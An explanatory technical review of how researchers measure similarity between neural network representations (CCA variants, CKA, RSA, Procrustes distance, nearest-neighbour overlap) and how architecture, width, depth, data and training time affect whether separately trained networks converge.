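# How Architecture, Scale, Training Data and Objective Affect Whether Neural Networks Learn Similar Representations

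## What is compared, and how similarity is measured

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the previous layer's output. The list of activations that a layer produces for one input is the layer's representation of that input. Representations result from training, which starts from random weights, rather than being specified in advance. Even so, separately trained networks often represent the same inputs in similar ways. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, named this phenomenon and made an early attempt to determine its extent. How similar two networks turn out to be depends on their design, their training and the measure used. Two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair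 of networks.

### Representations as matrices

To compare two networks, a researcher feeds both the same $n$ inputs and records the activations at one layer of each. The first network's activations form a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per unit. The second network's activations form a matrix $Y$, whose rows correspond to the same inputs in the same order, though it may have a different number of columns. For language models, each row often represents a token (a word or fragment of a word) instead of a whole text. Most methods then centre the matrices by subtracting each column's mean.

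Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across an image, so a layer with $c$ filters produces $c$ activations at each of $h \times w$ positions. Comparing such layers requires deciding how to arrange these positions in the activation matrix. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) treated each position as an extra row when comparing two versions of the same layer, which gives $c$ columns. Positions in different layers have no natural correspondence, so for those comparisons they kept one row per image and used all $h \times w \times c$ activations as columns. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) averaged over positions instead, which also gives $c$ columns. For a 32-by-32 map, using all the activations as columns gives about a thousand times as many columns as either alternative, and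 some measures are very sensitive to that number.

Comparing the two matrices column by column fails because the fifth unit of one network has no particular relation to the fifth unit of the other. Reordering a layer's units, along with their connections, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 512 units has 512 factorial such orderings, and the random initialization determines which one training produces.

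Even with the right ordering, units may not match one to one, because one network may represent in a single unit what another spreads over several. Li and colleagues therefore tried one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many matchings. Wang and colleagues (2018) later searched for groups of units in two networks that could reproduce each other by linear combination, and found only very small groups in intermediate layers. Raghu and colleagues showed that comparing single units can be misleading. They trained two small networks on the same regression task from different random starts. The most active units of the two networks traced different curves over the dataset, but some linear combinations of units gave curves that were nearly identical up to sign. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they kept only 25 such combinations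 from a layer of 512 units and lost almost no accuracy. They needed far more individual units, chosen either at random or by activation, to do as well.

### The factors that could make networks alike

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule, which includes the random starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, name scale, architecture, training objective and diversity of tasks as the drivers of similarity between large models. Between them these lists supply most of the candidates:

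- the type of architecture, for example convolutional network or transformer (a design in which each part of the input can draw on every other part);
- width and depth, meaning the number of units in each layer and the number of layers;
- the training data;
- the objective, which is the loss that training minimises, such as the error in predicting class labels, in matching two views of one image or in predicting the next token;
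- capability, meaning how well the finished model performs.

Capability results from the other four factors, and no one can set it directly, so a correlation between capability and similarity may be due to size or data.

Publicly released models usually differ in several of these respects at once. For example, a ResNet is a convolutional network that typically learns from labelled photographs, while the vision transformer in CLIP learns from images paired with captions. The two differ in architecture, data and objective, and probably in size and capability too. A low similarity score between them could come from any of these differences, and a high score would not show which of them do not reduce similarity. Isolating the effect of one factor requires controlled training, in which a researcher trains networks that differ only in that factor.

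### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for patterns that both networks contain in some linear combination of their units. It begins with the weighted sum of columns of $X$ and the weighted sum of columns of $Y$ that correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, subject to the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same network, and continues until the narrower layer, with $p_1$ units, runs out of directions. The result is a series of correlations $\rho_1 \geq \rho_2 \geq \dots$ between 0 and 1, and the usual score is their mean:

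$$\bar\rho_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i$$

Some studies average the squared canonical correlations instead. Applying any invertible linear map to a representation leaves the CCA score unchanged, whether the map rotates the representation, stretches some axes, shears it or mixes its units.

A drawback of the plain mean is that a direction accounting for almost none of the activity counts as much as the most prominent one. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), introduced by Raghu and colleagues, first reduces each matrix to the directions of greatest variance, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. Rotation and uniform scaling do not change the SVCCA score. Other invertible linear maps leave it unchanged only if the same directions are kept, because a strong enough stretch can move a minor direction above the threshold or a major one below it.

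Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions and replaces the mean with a weighted mean. Write $h_i$ for the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA finds in $X$, and $x_j$ for the activations of unit $j$ in $X$. Then

$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

so a direction counts for more when it accounts for more of the layer's activity. Morcos and colleagues proposed the weighting after they noticed that many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had levelled off, which suggested that those directions were noise. In a synthetic test they mixed shared and unshared dimensions in varying proportions. The plain mean understated the shared structure as noise increased, SVCCA did somewhat better, and the weighted mean hardly moved. The weights come from only one of the two networks,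 however, so swapping the networks can change the score. PWCCA ignores uniform scaling of either representation, but it ignores rotations and other invertible linear maps only in the network that does not supply the weights.

CCA cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs, if their activations are linearly independent across inputs. In such a layer, some weighted sum of the units can reproduce any list of values, one per input. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that every measure that ignores all invertible linear maps, as CCA does, therefore gives the same result for every such layer. Convolutional layers can have more units than the training set has images, so the problem arises in practice.

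### Measures built on relations between inputs

The remaining measures avoid matching units by working with relations between inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in the linear form that Kornblith and colleagues recommended, starts from the dot products between the representations of every pair of inputs. Each network thus yields an $n \times n$ table, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long vector. For centred matrices this simplifies to

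$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations, reflections, reorderings of the units and uniform scaling, but it does respond to the stretching of single axes. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it explains in both networks. Another version replaces the dot product with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a similarity that falls off with distance, and a bandwidth setting controls how much weight small distances receive.

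Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where the correspondence problem is worse because no one can say which voxel in one person's brain scan matches which voxel in another's. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes its basic object, a square table of the dissimilarities between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli. RSA compares two systems by correlating their tables, so it needs no mapping between their units, as the review *Representational geometry* points out. The correlation is often a rank correlation over the entries above the diagonal. With rank correlation and Euclidean distances, RSA is unaffected by rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and any other distortion that keeps all the distances in the same order. Other dissimilarity measures give other invariances.

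Procrustes distance does go back to the units, but it permits only rigid alignment. It is the error that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$ of one representation onto the other:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I}\lVert Y - XQ\rVert_F$$

Procrustes distance ignores rotations and reflections, and it also ignores uniform scaling if both matrices are first scaled to unit norm. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures by Klabunde and colleagues, describes one variant that skips this scaling and another that restricts $Q$ to reorderings of the units. Unlike the other scores, Procrustes distance is 0 when two representations match perfectly.

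Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap uses the least information. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it as follows. For each input $i$, find the $k$ other inputs that lie closest to it in $X$, and call this set $N_X(i)$; do the same in $Y$; and take the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{mKNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

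The score depends only on which $k$ neighbours each input has, so rearranging the larger distances has no effect if those neighbours stay the same. It therefore measures local similarity, meaning agreement on which inputs lie close together. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance measure global similarity, meaning agreement on the whole pattern of distances.

### Four inputs, two models

A small example shows how much the measures' results can differ. Model A has two units and maps four inputs to the corners of a rectangle, (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Model B triples the first coordinate, so the same inputs are at (3, 2), (3, −2), (−3, 2) and (−3, −2). Both activation matrices are already centred.

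Each unit of A correlates perfectly with the corresponding unit of B, so the mean CCA correlation is 1. SVCCA also gives 1 because neither axis has low enough variance for it to drop, and PWCCA gives 1 because it takes a weighted mean of the same two correlations.

Linear CKA needs three small matrices. The sum of squares on the first axis is 4 × 1² = 4 for A and 4 × 3² = 36 for B; on the second axis it is 4 × 2² = 16 for both. The cross-products are 4 × (1 × 3) = 12 and 4 × (2 × 2) = 16, and all other entries are zero. Therefore

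$$\text{CKA} = \frac{12^2+16^2}{\sqrt{4^2+16^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+16^2}} = \frac{400}{\sqrt{272}\,\sqrt{1552}} \approx \frac{400}{649.7} \approx 0.62$$

In model A, the input at (1, 2) is 2 away from the input at (−1, 2), 4 from the one at (1, −2), and about 4.5 from the one at the opposite corner. In model B the corresponding distances are 6, 4 and about 7.2. Its nearest neighbour is therefore the first of these three inputs in A and the second in B. By symmetry, all four inputs have different nearest neighbours in the two models, so the nearest-neighbour overlap at $k=1$ is 0. At $k=2$ each input has the same two nearest neighbours in both models, so the overlap is 1.

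RSA falls in between. In each model, the six distances between points form three pairs of equal distances. The models differ only in which pair is shortest and which is second shortest, so the rank correlation is 0.5. For Procrustes distance, no rotation brings the two sets of points closer to each other. Each point is 2 away from its counterpart, so the distance is √(4 × 2²) = 4, or about 0.51 after both matrices are scaled to unit norm.

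| Measure | Changes it ignores | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map | 1 |
| SVCCA | rotation, uniform scaling; other invertible linear maps only if the same directions survive the cut | 1 |
| PWCCA | uniform scaling; other invertible linear maps in one of the two networks only | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.62 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, anything else that keeps the order of distances | 0.5 |
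| Procrustes distance (unit norm) | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.51 (0 is a perfect match) |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap | anything that keeps each input's k neighbours | 0 at k = 1, 1 at k = 2 |

Whether A and B really differ depends on whether we care about what a later layer could extract from a representation or what training tends to do with it. There are sound arguments for both criteria. Raghu and colleagues disregarded the stretch because the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and suitable weights can undo any invertible linear map, so the two models offer the next layer the same information. Kornblith and colleagues replied that scale affects training, since in the linear case gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance. They also observed that networks from different random starts develop similar large principal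 components, so the scale of a direction seems to be something networks share and a similarity measure should reflect.

### Matching layers across random starts

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed an empirical check. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random initialization, each layer in one should be most similar to the same layer in the other. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, left out the final output layer, and counted how often the corresponding layer had the highest similarity score. Guessing among the nine remaining layers would succeed about 11% of the time. They repeated the check on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with twelve sublayers, using the representations of 75,804 tokens. They compared activations from four points within each sublayer, and guessing would succeed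 about 8% of the time.

| Measure | Convolutional network: correct matches (%) | Transformer: lowest and highest over four read-out points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression (variance explained) | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
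| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, medium bandwidth | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

On the convolutional networks, CKA was almost always right. The CCA-based measures performed at about chance, except for mean CCA correlation, which did much worse. Changing the SVCCA threshold did not help. Kernel bandwidth did matter, and RBF CKA fell to 80.6% at the narrowest setting. Normalisation mattered more. Without the division that removes overall scale, linear CKA reached only 22.2%.

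The transformer results are cited less often, and they weaken the case against CCA considerably. Every measure passed, and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four read-out points. The largest gap was 95.2% to 73.6%, at the point after the residual connection, where a sublayer adds its output to its input. CCA may have done better here partly because all layers in these transformers have the same width, whereas the convolutional network's layers vary in size. CCA's failure in 2019 was therefore specific to a particular kind of network and a particular ratio of units to inputs.

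The check also tests only whether a measure can match layers, and a measure that does this perfectly can still miss differences that affect what a network does. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether measures respond when important directions are deleted from a representation, whether they stay steady across random starts, and whether they track how well networks perform on data unlike their training data. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. This is partly because of their formulas. When two representations share the same principal directions, as A and B do above, squared Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences in their extents along those directions. Linear CKA multiplies their squared extents instead, so the largest directions dominate and moderate changes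 elsewhere have little effect. Kornblith and colleagues did not include Procrustes distance, RSA or neighbour overlap in their layer-matching test, so its results cannot rank those measures against CKA.

### What counts as a high score

A CKA score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a reference, and the most useful one is the seed baseline. This is the similarity between two copies of one model trained with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices. The layer-matching test also assumes that such copies should be alike. Suppose two different architectures score 0.80. If two copies of either architecture score about 0.82, the change of architecture has made almost no difference. If the copies score 0.97, it has made a substantial one. The baseline varies with the layer and the width of the network, so each comparison needs its own.

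The seed baseline is a practical reference, and it is usually below perfect similarity. Morcos and colleagues found PWCCA distances well above zero in the later layers of networks that differed only in their random initialization. Kornblith and colleagues found that two such networks agree mainly in the directions of largest variance. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the two networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA and still differ considerably in the directions of smaller variance.

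Scores also have a chance baseline, the value that unrelated representations would get. Gröger and colleagues show that for many measures this baseline is above zero and grows with the width and depth of the models. For mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap it is $k/(n-1)$, which is one third in the four-point example at $k=1$.

### Convergence across models and settling during training

Researchers use the word "converge" in two senses. Li and colleagues used "convergent learning" to mean that separately trained networks end up with similar representations of the same inputs. This is convergence across models, and measuring it means comparing two networks. Raghu and colleagues reported that networks converge "from the bottom up" after comparing each layer with its own state at the end of training. This is settling during training, in which a layer approaches its final representation, and it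 can be observed in a single network. Morcos and colleagues used the verb in both senses within one abstract. Neither process implies the other. A layer can settle early into a representation that no other network shares, and two networks can resemble each other while both are still changing.

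## The order in which layers settle and come to agree during training

A researcher can watch settling in a single network by saving copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Raghu and colleagues did this in 2017, with SVCCA as their measure. Write $X_\ell(t)$ for the activation matrix of layer $\ell$ after $t$ training steps, and $T$ for the last step. For each layer they computed

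$$s_\ell(t) = \text{SVCCA}\big(X_\ell(t),\,X_\ell(T)\big)$$

The score reaches 1 at the end of training by definition, so the informative part is how soon each layer comes close to it.

Layers near the input approached their final representations before higher layers did in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with four convolutional layers and the other a residual network, which has connections that bypass blocks of layers. The very top layers did not fit this pattern. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time, also settled from the bottom up when trained to predict text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English.

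SVCCA did badly in the layer-matching test on convolutional networks, but that result matters less here because comparing two versions of one layer uses matrices with far more rows than columns.

A more serious caveat is that some of the order arises because layers are stacked. Each layer's representation depends on the weights of every layer below it, so a high layer can hardly settle while the layers beneath it are still changing. The same order could therefore appear even if every layer's weights changed at the same pace. Lower layers may also need to change less. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) reports that the earliest convolutional layers compute nearly linear functions of the image even before training, and that training adjusts them only slightly. Most linear maps don't affect SVCCA scores, so a layer that is close to linear both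 before and after training will score high from the first step.

### Freeze training

If the lower layers settle early, later updates to them achieve little. Raghu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method that stops updating the layers one after another, starting from the input. On their linear schedule, layer $\ell$ of $L$ stops changing after a fraction $\ell/L$ of the training time, so the third layer of a ten-layer network stops at 30%. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks in the same way.

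Freezing saves computation because gradients pass from the output down towards the input, and the calculation can stop at the lowest layer still learning. If ten layers require equal computation, freezing saves an average of 45% of the gradient computation over the run. The network still has to compute every layer's activations.

Both networks also generalised better with freezing, on average over ten runs. Raghu and colleagues compared the effect to early stopping, with a separate stopping point for each layer. The freezing result is firmer evidence than the similarity scores alone because it shows that the networks did not need the later changes to their lower layers. It does not show that the bottom-up order itself matters; testing that would require a comparison run that froze the upper layers first.

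### Why the lower layers might settle first

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that shallower layers tend to settle faster than deeper ones. Their explanation is that the loss is flatter for shallower layers around the low point that training moves the weights towards. The gradient then changes less from one step to the next, so it is a more reliable guide to where the weights should go.

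However, flatness does not always speed up learning. Suppose the loss is a parabola in one weight, with curvature $h$, and the learning rate is $\eta$. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a curvature of 1 leaves 90% of the distance after one step, while a curvature of 10 removes all of it. At a curvature of 19, the step overshoots and the weight lands on the other side of the minimum, 90% as far away as before. In this simple model, a flatter layer learns faster only if the sharper layer overshoots, which requires a high learning rate relative to the curvature. If the explanation is right, the order in which layers settle should depend partly on the learning rate.

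*On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* gives another reason to expect such a dependence. It models networks with normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and tracks each layer's effective learning rate, roughly how much an update changes the weights relative to their size. At any constant learning rate, the effective rates of different layers eventually become equal, even if the gradients explode at the start. Above a critical learning rate, which depends only on the current effective rates, the gaps between layers widen. The relative speed of two layers can therefore change during a single run.

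Chen and colleagues also report that shallower layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function and deeper layers the high-frequency ones. Low-frequency components vary slowly as the input changes, while high-frequency components can take very different values for similar inputs. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) had already shown, for regression on uniformly distributed data, that networks learn low frequencies much faster than high ones. If shallower layers learn the low frequencies, they should therefore settle first. But the 2019 analysis concerns the function that a whole shallow network computes, so only Chen and colleagues' evidence links different frequencies to different layers.

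### Where the bottom-up order fails

In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues divided the change in training loss at each step among the network's parameters, then summed the shares within each layer. The layers learned in sync rather than one after another, and their progress often peaked at exactly the same iteration. Some entire layers increased the loss over the whole of training, moving on average against the gradient, which Lan and colleagues suspect comes from a lag in an oscillating process. At any given step, barely more than half of the parameters reduced the loss.

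This is compatible with the results of Raghu and colleagues, because a layer's share of the improvement in loss and its distance from its final representation are different quantities. All layers can contribute at once while the lower ones reach their final representations earlier. The finding does rule out the possibility that the network completes one layer before it starts on the next.

The architecture and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affect how clear the order is. Lu and colleagues summarise experiments by Sharon and Dar (2025), who found that similarity passes through distinct phases during training. The layers changed more closely together in vision transformers, and also under stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of the common optimisers. The bottom-up order is best supported for the representations of convolutional networks trained on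 small images, except in the layers nearest the output. The evidence is weaker for text, where it comes from a small recurrent network, and weaker still for transformers.

### When two networks come to agree

Convergence across models requires a different comparison. For two networks trained from different seeds, the quantity of interest is

$$a_\ell(t) = \text{sim}\big(X^{(1)}_\ell(t),\,X^{(2)}_\ell(t)\big)$$

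where the superscripts mark the two networks. This score can stay flat while both networks change considerably, provided that they change in the same way.

Kapoor and colleagues tracked how layers came to agree during training in pairs of networks that differed only in their seeds. They used two ResNets and two VGG networks, which are convolutional networks without residual connections. They trained each pair on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), or on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, for 80. To compare two layers, they fitted a map from one to the other and correlated the mapped activations with the actual ones. The map was any linear map, a rotation or reflection (the Procrustes alignment), or a reordering of the units. Because their Procrustes score is a correlation, it is higher when two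 representations are more alike, unlike the Procrustes distance. They took activations only from the central position of each convolutional feature map, but choosing a random position made almost no difference.

In the fully trained networks, agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth under all three kinds of map. Free linear maps scored only slightly better than rotations, so two seeds differ mainly by a rotation, with little stretching or shearing. Reordering alone gave lower scores. On ImageNet, each network's lowest-scoring layer scored between 0.20 and 0.29 under reordering, and its highest-scoring layer between 0.72 and 0.80. When Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations before reordering them, those ranges dropped to 0.14 to 0.18 and 0.56 to 0.74. Individual units therefore match across seeds to some extent, so the seeds share more than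 a set of directions. Vision transformers showed no such drop. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the convolutional networks' activation function sets negative values to zero. Reordering the units would keep it that way, but an arbitrary rotation would produce negative values again.

Raghu and colleagues had instead found that, between two copies of their CIFAR-10 network trained from different seeds, the first and last layers were similar and the middle layers less so. One possible reason for the difference is that their network ended in fully connected layers and class scores, which the labels constrain directly, while Kapoor and colleagues concentrated on convolutional layers. Both studies found that the early layers were similar. Kapoor and colleagues also compared brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs and found a similar decline,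 with less agreement in the higher visual areas than in the early ones.

Kapoor and colleagues computed the Procrustes score for untrained networks and after each of the first ten epochs. Surprisingly, most of the eventual agreement was present after one epoch, long before accuracy stopped rising. Agreement rose mostly in the deeper layers, while in the first convolutional layers it hardly changed and in some cases fell slightly. The same early plateau appeared on both datasets, in vision transformers, and in ResNets trained with MoCo, a self-supervised method that matches different views of the same image without labels.

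This differs from the bottom-up order that Raghu and colleagues reported, in which the higher layers settle later. But the two results are hard to compare with only one measurement per epoch, because a bottom-up sequence could finish within the first epoch and not appear in the scores.

### Agreement on unfamiliar images

Agreement in deeper layers also depends on the input images. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 17 altered image sets, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy images and photographs in which the texture of one class covers the shape of another. Early layers agreed about as well as they did on ordinary photographs. Deeper layers agreed less, and least on the image sets where the networks were least accurate. The relation between agreement and accuracy was minimal in the first layers and grew stronger with depth.

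A deep layer's similarity score on ordinary test images overstates how alike two networks are in general. Networks trained from different seeds can represent familiar photographs in much the same way but respond differently to drawings of the same objects. The relation between agreement and accuracy does not show that agreement makes networks accurate, since distorting an image could reduce both.

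### Task, inputs or early learning

Agreement between networks levels off after one epoch, so Kapoor and colleagues attribute it mainly to the shared inputs, the architecture and the early dynamics of learning. They argue that agreement would keep rising as the networks got better at the task if it came mostly from the difficulty of the task. That common explanation, known as the contravariance principle, holds that a difficult task has few good solutions, so networks that solve it must resemble each other. Kapoor and colleagues trace the idea to work by Cao and Yamins in 2021.

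They considered whether two networks at the same epoch might match only because both were passing through the same stages in step. To test this, they compared each checkpoint with a fully trained network. The similarity score again rose steeply in the first epoch and then levelled off, so the early representations already resembled the final ones. They also cited Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), who found that most of the reorganisation happens in the first few hundred iterations and that shuffling or resetting the weights during that period badly damaged the final accuracy.

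There is good evidence that the last gains in accuracy contribute little to agreement. The task could still be a cause, because networks learn much of it in the first epoch, which in ImageNet covers more than a million labelled images. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say when within that epoch agreement arises, and that their measures may miss small changes that matter for the task. The MoCo results show that class labels are unnecessary for agreement, but MoCo also trains networks on a demanding task.

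Their untrained networks share an architecture and receive the same test images, so any agreement between them comes from those two factors alone. Training raised the mean Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494%, to about six times the untrained value, in the second half. Most of the agreement in deep layers therefore comes from learning, and only a small part from architecture and inputs alone. The timing shows only that this learning happens early.

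Early agreement also does not refute the contravariance principle, which concerns which solutions are possible, not how soon training approaches them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) still defends the idea, tying strong alignment to minimal solutions of hard tasks. A direct test would train networks on the same images in the same order but with different tasks, including one with random labels. If their deep layers still agreed after one epoch, the case that shared inputs explain early agreement would be much stronger.

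### Pythia's checkpoints

Pythia, a family of transformer language models, allows a finer view of the early period because its developers released many checkpoints from each training run. Kapoor and colleagues compared copies of the 160-million-parameter Pythia that differed only in their seeds, at 154 checkpoints and at the beginning, middle and end of the network. They fed the models sentences from a standard test of sentence similarity and measured agreement with the Procrustes score.

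Agreement rose early at all three depths and peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, or about 3% of the 300 billion used in training. It then stayed level or declined slightly, although the models kept improving at next-token prediction until the end of training. In the finished models, agreement remained high across all layers, so the decline with depth seen in image networks does not occur in all networks.

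Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found similar timing across architectures when they compared checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, a transformer, with a fully trained Mamba of the same size. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a fixed-size state from token to token, whereas a transformer attends to all earlier tokens. They measured similarity with mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap at $k = 10$ on 10,000 tokens of educational web text, and with CKA after whitening, a linear transformation that gives every direction the same variance.

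On both measures, Pythia's similarity to Mamba was already high after 5,000 steps, about 4% of its training. At that point, Pythia was about as similar to the fully trained Mamba as to its own final state. Its neighbourhoods came only slightly closer to Mamba's during the rest of training.

The global geometry of Pythia's representations took longer to settle. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the share of variance along the most prominent direction and how evenly the variance spreads over all directions. Both measures approached their final values steadily and stabilised about 25% of the way through training. The effective number of dimensions rose and then fell.

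The 25% figure describes Pythia alone. It is the point in training when the overall shape of Pythia's representations stops changing, and the finished Pythia and Mamba still differ greatly in that shape. The results therefore do not show that two models agree locally at 4% of training and globally at 25%. The 25% figure is also consistent with the early peak that Kapoor and colleagues found in the Procrustes score, a global measure, because two seeds of one architecture can change their overall shape together and remain aligned throughout.

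Mamba had no intermediate checkpoints available, so the comparison shows when Pythia came to resemble the fully trained Mamba but not when Mamba reached that state. The two architectures may arrive at similar neighbourhoods at quite different speeds.

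## Networks of different width and depth

Two copies of a network trained from different seeds usually agree more closely when the network is wide. Morcos and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a network of eleven convolutional layers of 64 to 512 filters each. They scaled every layer's width by one of 13 factors between 0.25 and 7, trained five copies at each size on CIFAR-10, and measured the PWCCA distance (one minus the PWCCA score) between every pair of copies. The distance fell as the networks widened. To keep the comparison fair, they used random samples of 128 filters from the final layer at every size. If anything, this worked against the wide networks, because 128 filters are a smaller share of a wide layer.

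The groups with smaller distances also classified test images more accurately (the correlation between accuracy and distance was −0.96). Morcos and colleagues suggested that the distance, which they computed from training images, might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set. But width varied across these groups and could have affected both accuracy and distance, so the correlation is little evidence that more capable networks of the same size have more similar representations.

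Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with linear CKA in networks with eight convolutional layers of equal width. As width increased, the CKA between networks trained from different seeds approached 1, levelling off at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones. Part of such a rise can come from the similarity expected by chance, which grows with width.

They also compared every network with the widest one they trained. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest. If narrow networks were just noisy versions of wide ones, they should be more similar to the widest network than to each other, because that comparison would include noise from only one network instead of two. Narrow networks therefore seem to share consistent differences from wide ones.

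### Networks that memorise

Networks can reach near-zero training loss on random labels, but only by memorising the label of each image. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. In the early layers, networks were equally similar to each other within both groups. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. A memorising network was no more similar to another memorising network than to one that had learned the true labels.

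At the output, the memorising networks necessarily agreed closely on the training images, but they did not on test images. The networks in each group shared an architecture, images and labels, so sharing these is not enough to make deep layers agree. The labels must also relate to the images in a way that a network can learn. The experiment compared the networks only after training, so it does not show whether the two groups already differed in the first epoch, when most of the agreement between seeds appears.

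### Adding layers

Depth is harder to study than width because networks of different depths have no obvious pairing of layers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a ten-layer convolutional network two, four or eight times. Repeating them twice raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 94.8%, but accuracy was only 93.7% with four repeats (34 layers) and 91.3% with eight (66 layers). In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to that of the last layer. When simple classifiers were trained on each layer's representation, their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added almost nothing.

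In comparisons of networks of different depths, the deeper network's extra layers appeared to fit in between the layers of the shallower one. A layer halfway up a shallow network would then correspond to one about halfway up a deep network.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, varied the width and depth of ResNets. Their deep networks had 32 to 164 layers at the standard width. Their wide networks had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the standard number of channels. They trained ten copies of each on CIFAR-10 and computed linear CKA between every pair of layers within a network. Ordinary CKA requires holding the activations for all images in memory at once, so they averaged its components over batches of 256 images, using an estimator whose value does not depend on the batch size.

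Plotting these scores as a heatmap, with the layers in order along both axes, gives a checkerboard for small ResNets, because activations just after a residual connection resemble each other more than they resemble activations inside a residual block. As the networks became wider or deeper, a large square of high similarity appeared, which Nguyen and colleagues called the block structure. It was mostly in the last two of the ResNet's three stages of layers. It also appeared in networks without residual connections, and in every training run of the large networks they examined, though its position and size varied.

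Block structure depends on a network's capacity relative to its training data. With the architecture fixed, training on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10 made block structure appear in narrower networks too. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, it appeared only at greater depths than on CIFAR-10.

### The first principal component

To see what the layers in a block share, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote linear CKA in terms of principal components, the directions of greatest variance in a representation. Write $u_X^i$ for the values that the inputs take on the $i$-th component of $X$, scaled to unit length, and $\lambda_X^i$ for the variance along it. Then

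$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

One large component can outweigh all the others in CKA. Suppose two layers each have one component with 90% of the variance and ten components with 1% each. If they share only the large component, their CKA is 0.81/0.811, or about 0.999. If they share all ten small components but not the large one, their CKA is 0.001/0.811, or about 0.001, although their mean CCA correlation would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

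Layers inside the block structure had a dominant first principal component, which stayed nearly the same from one layer to the next. Removing this component from the representations almost eliminated the block structure. Networks without block structure had no such component.

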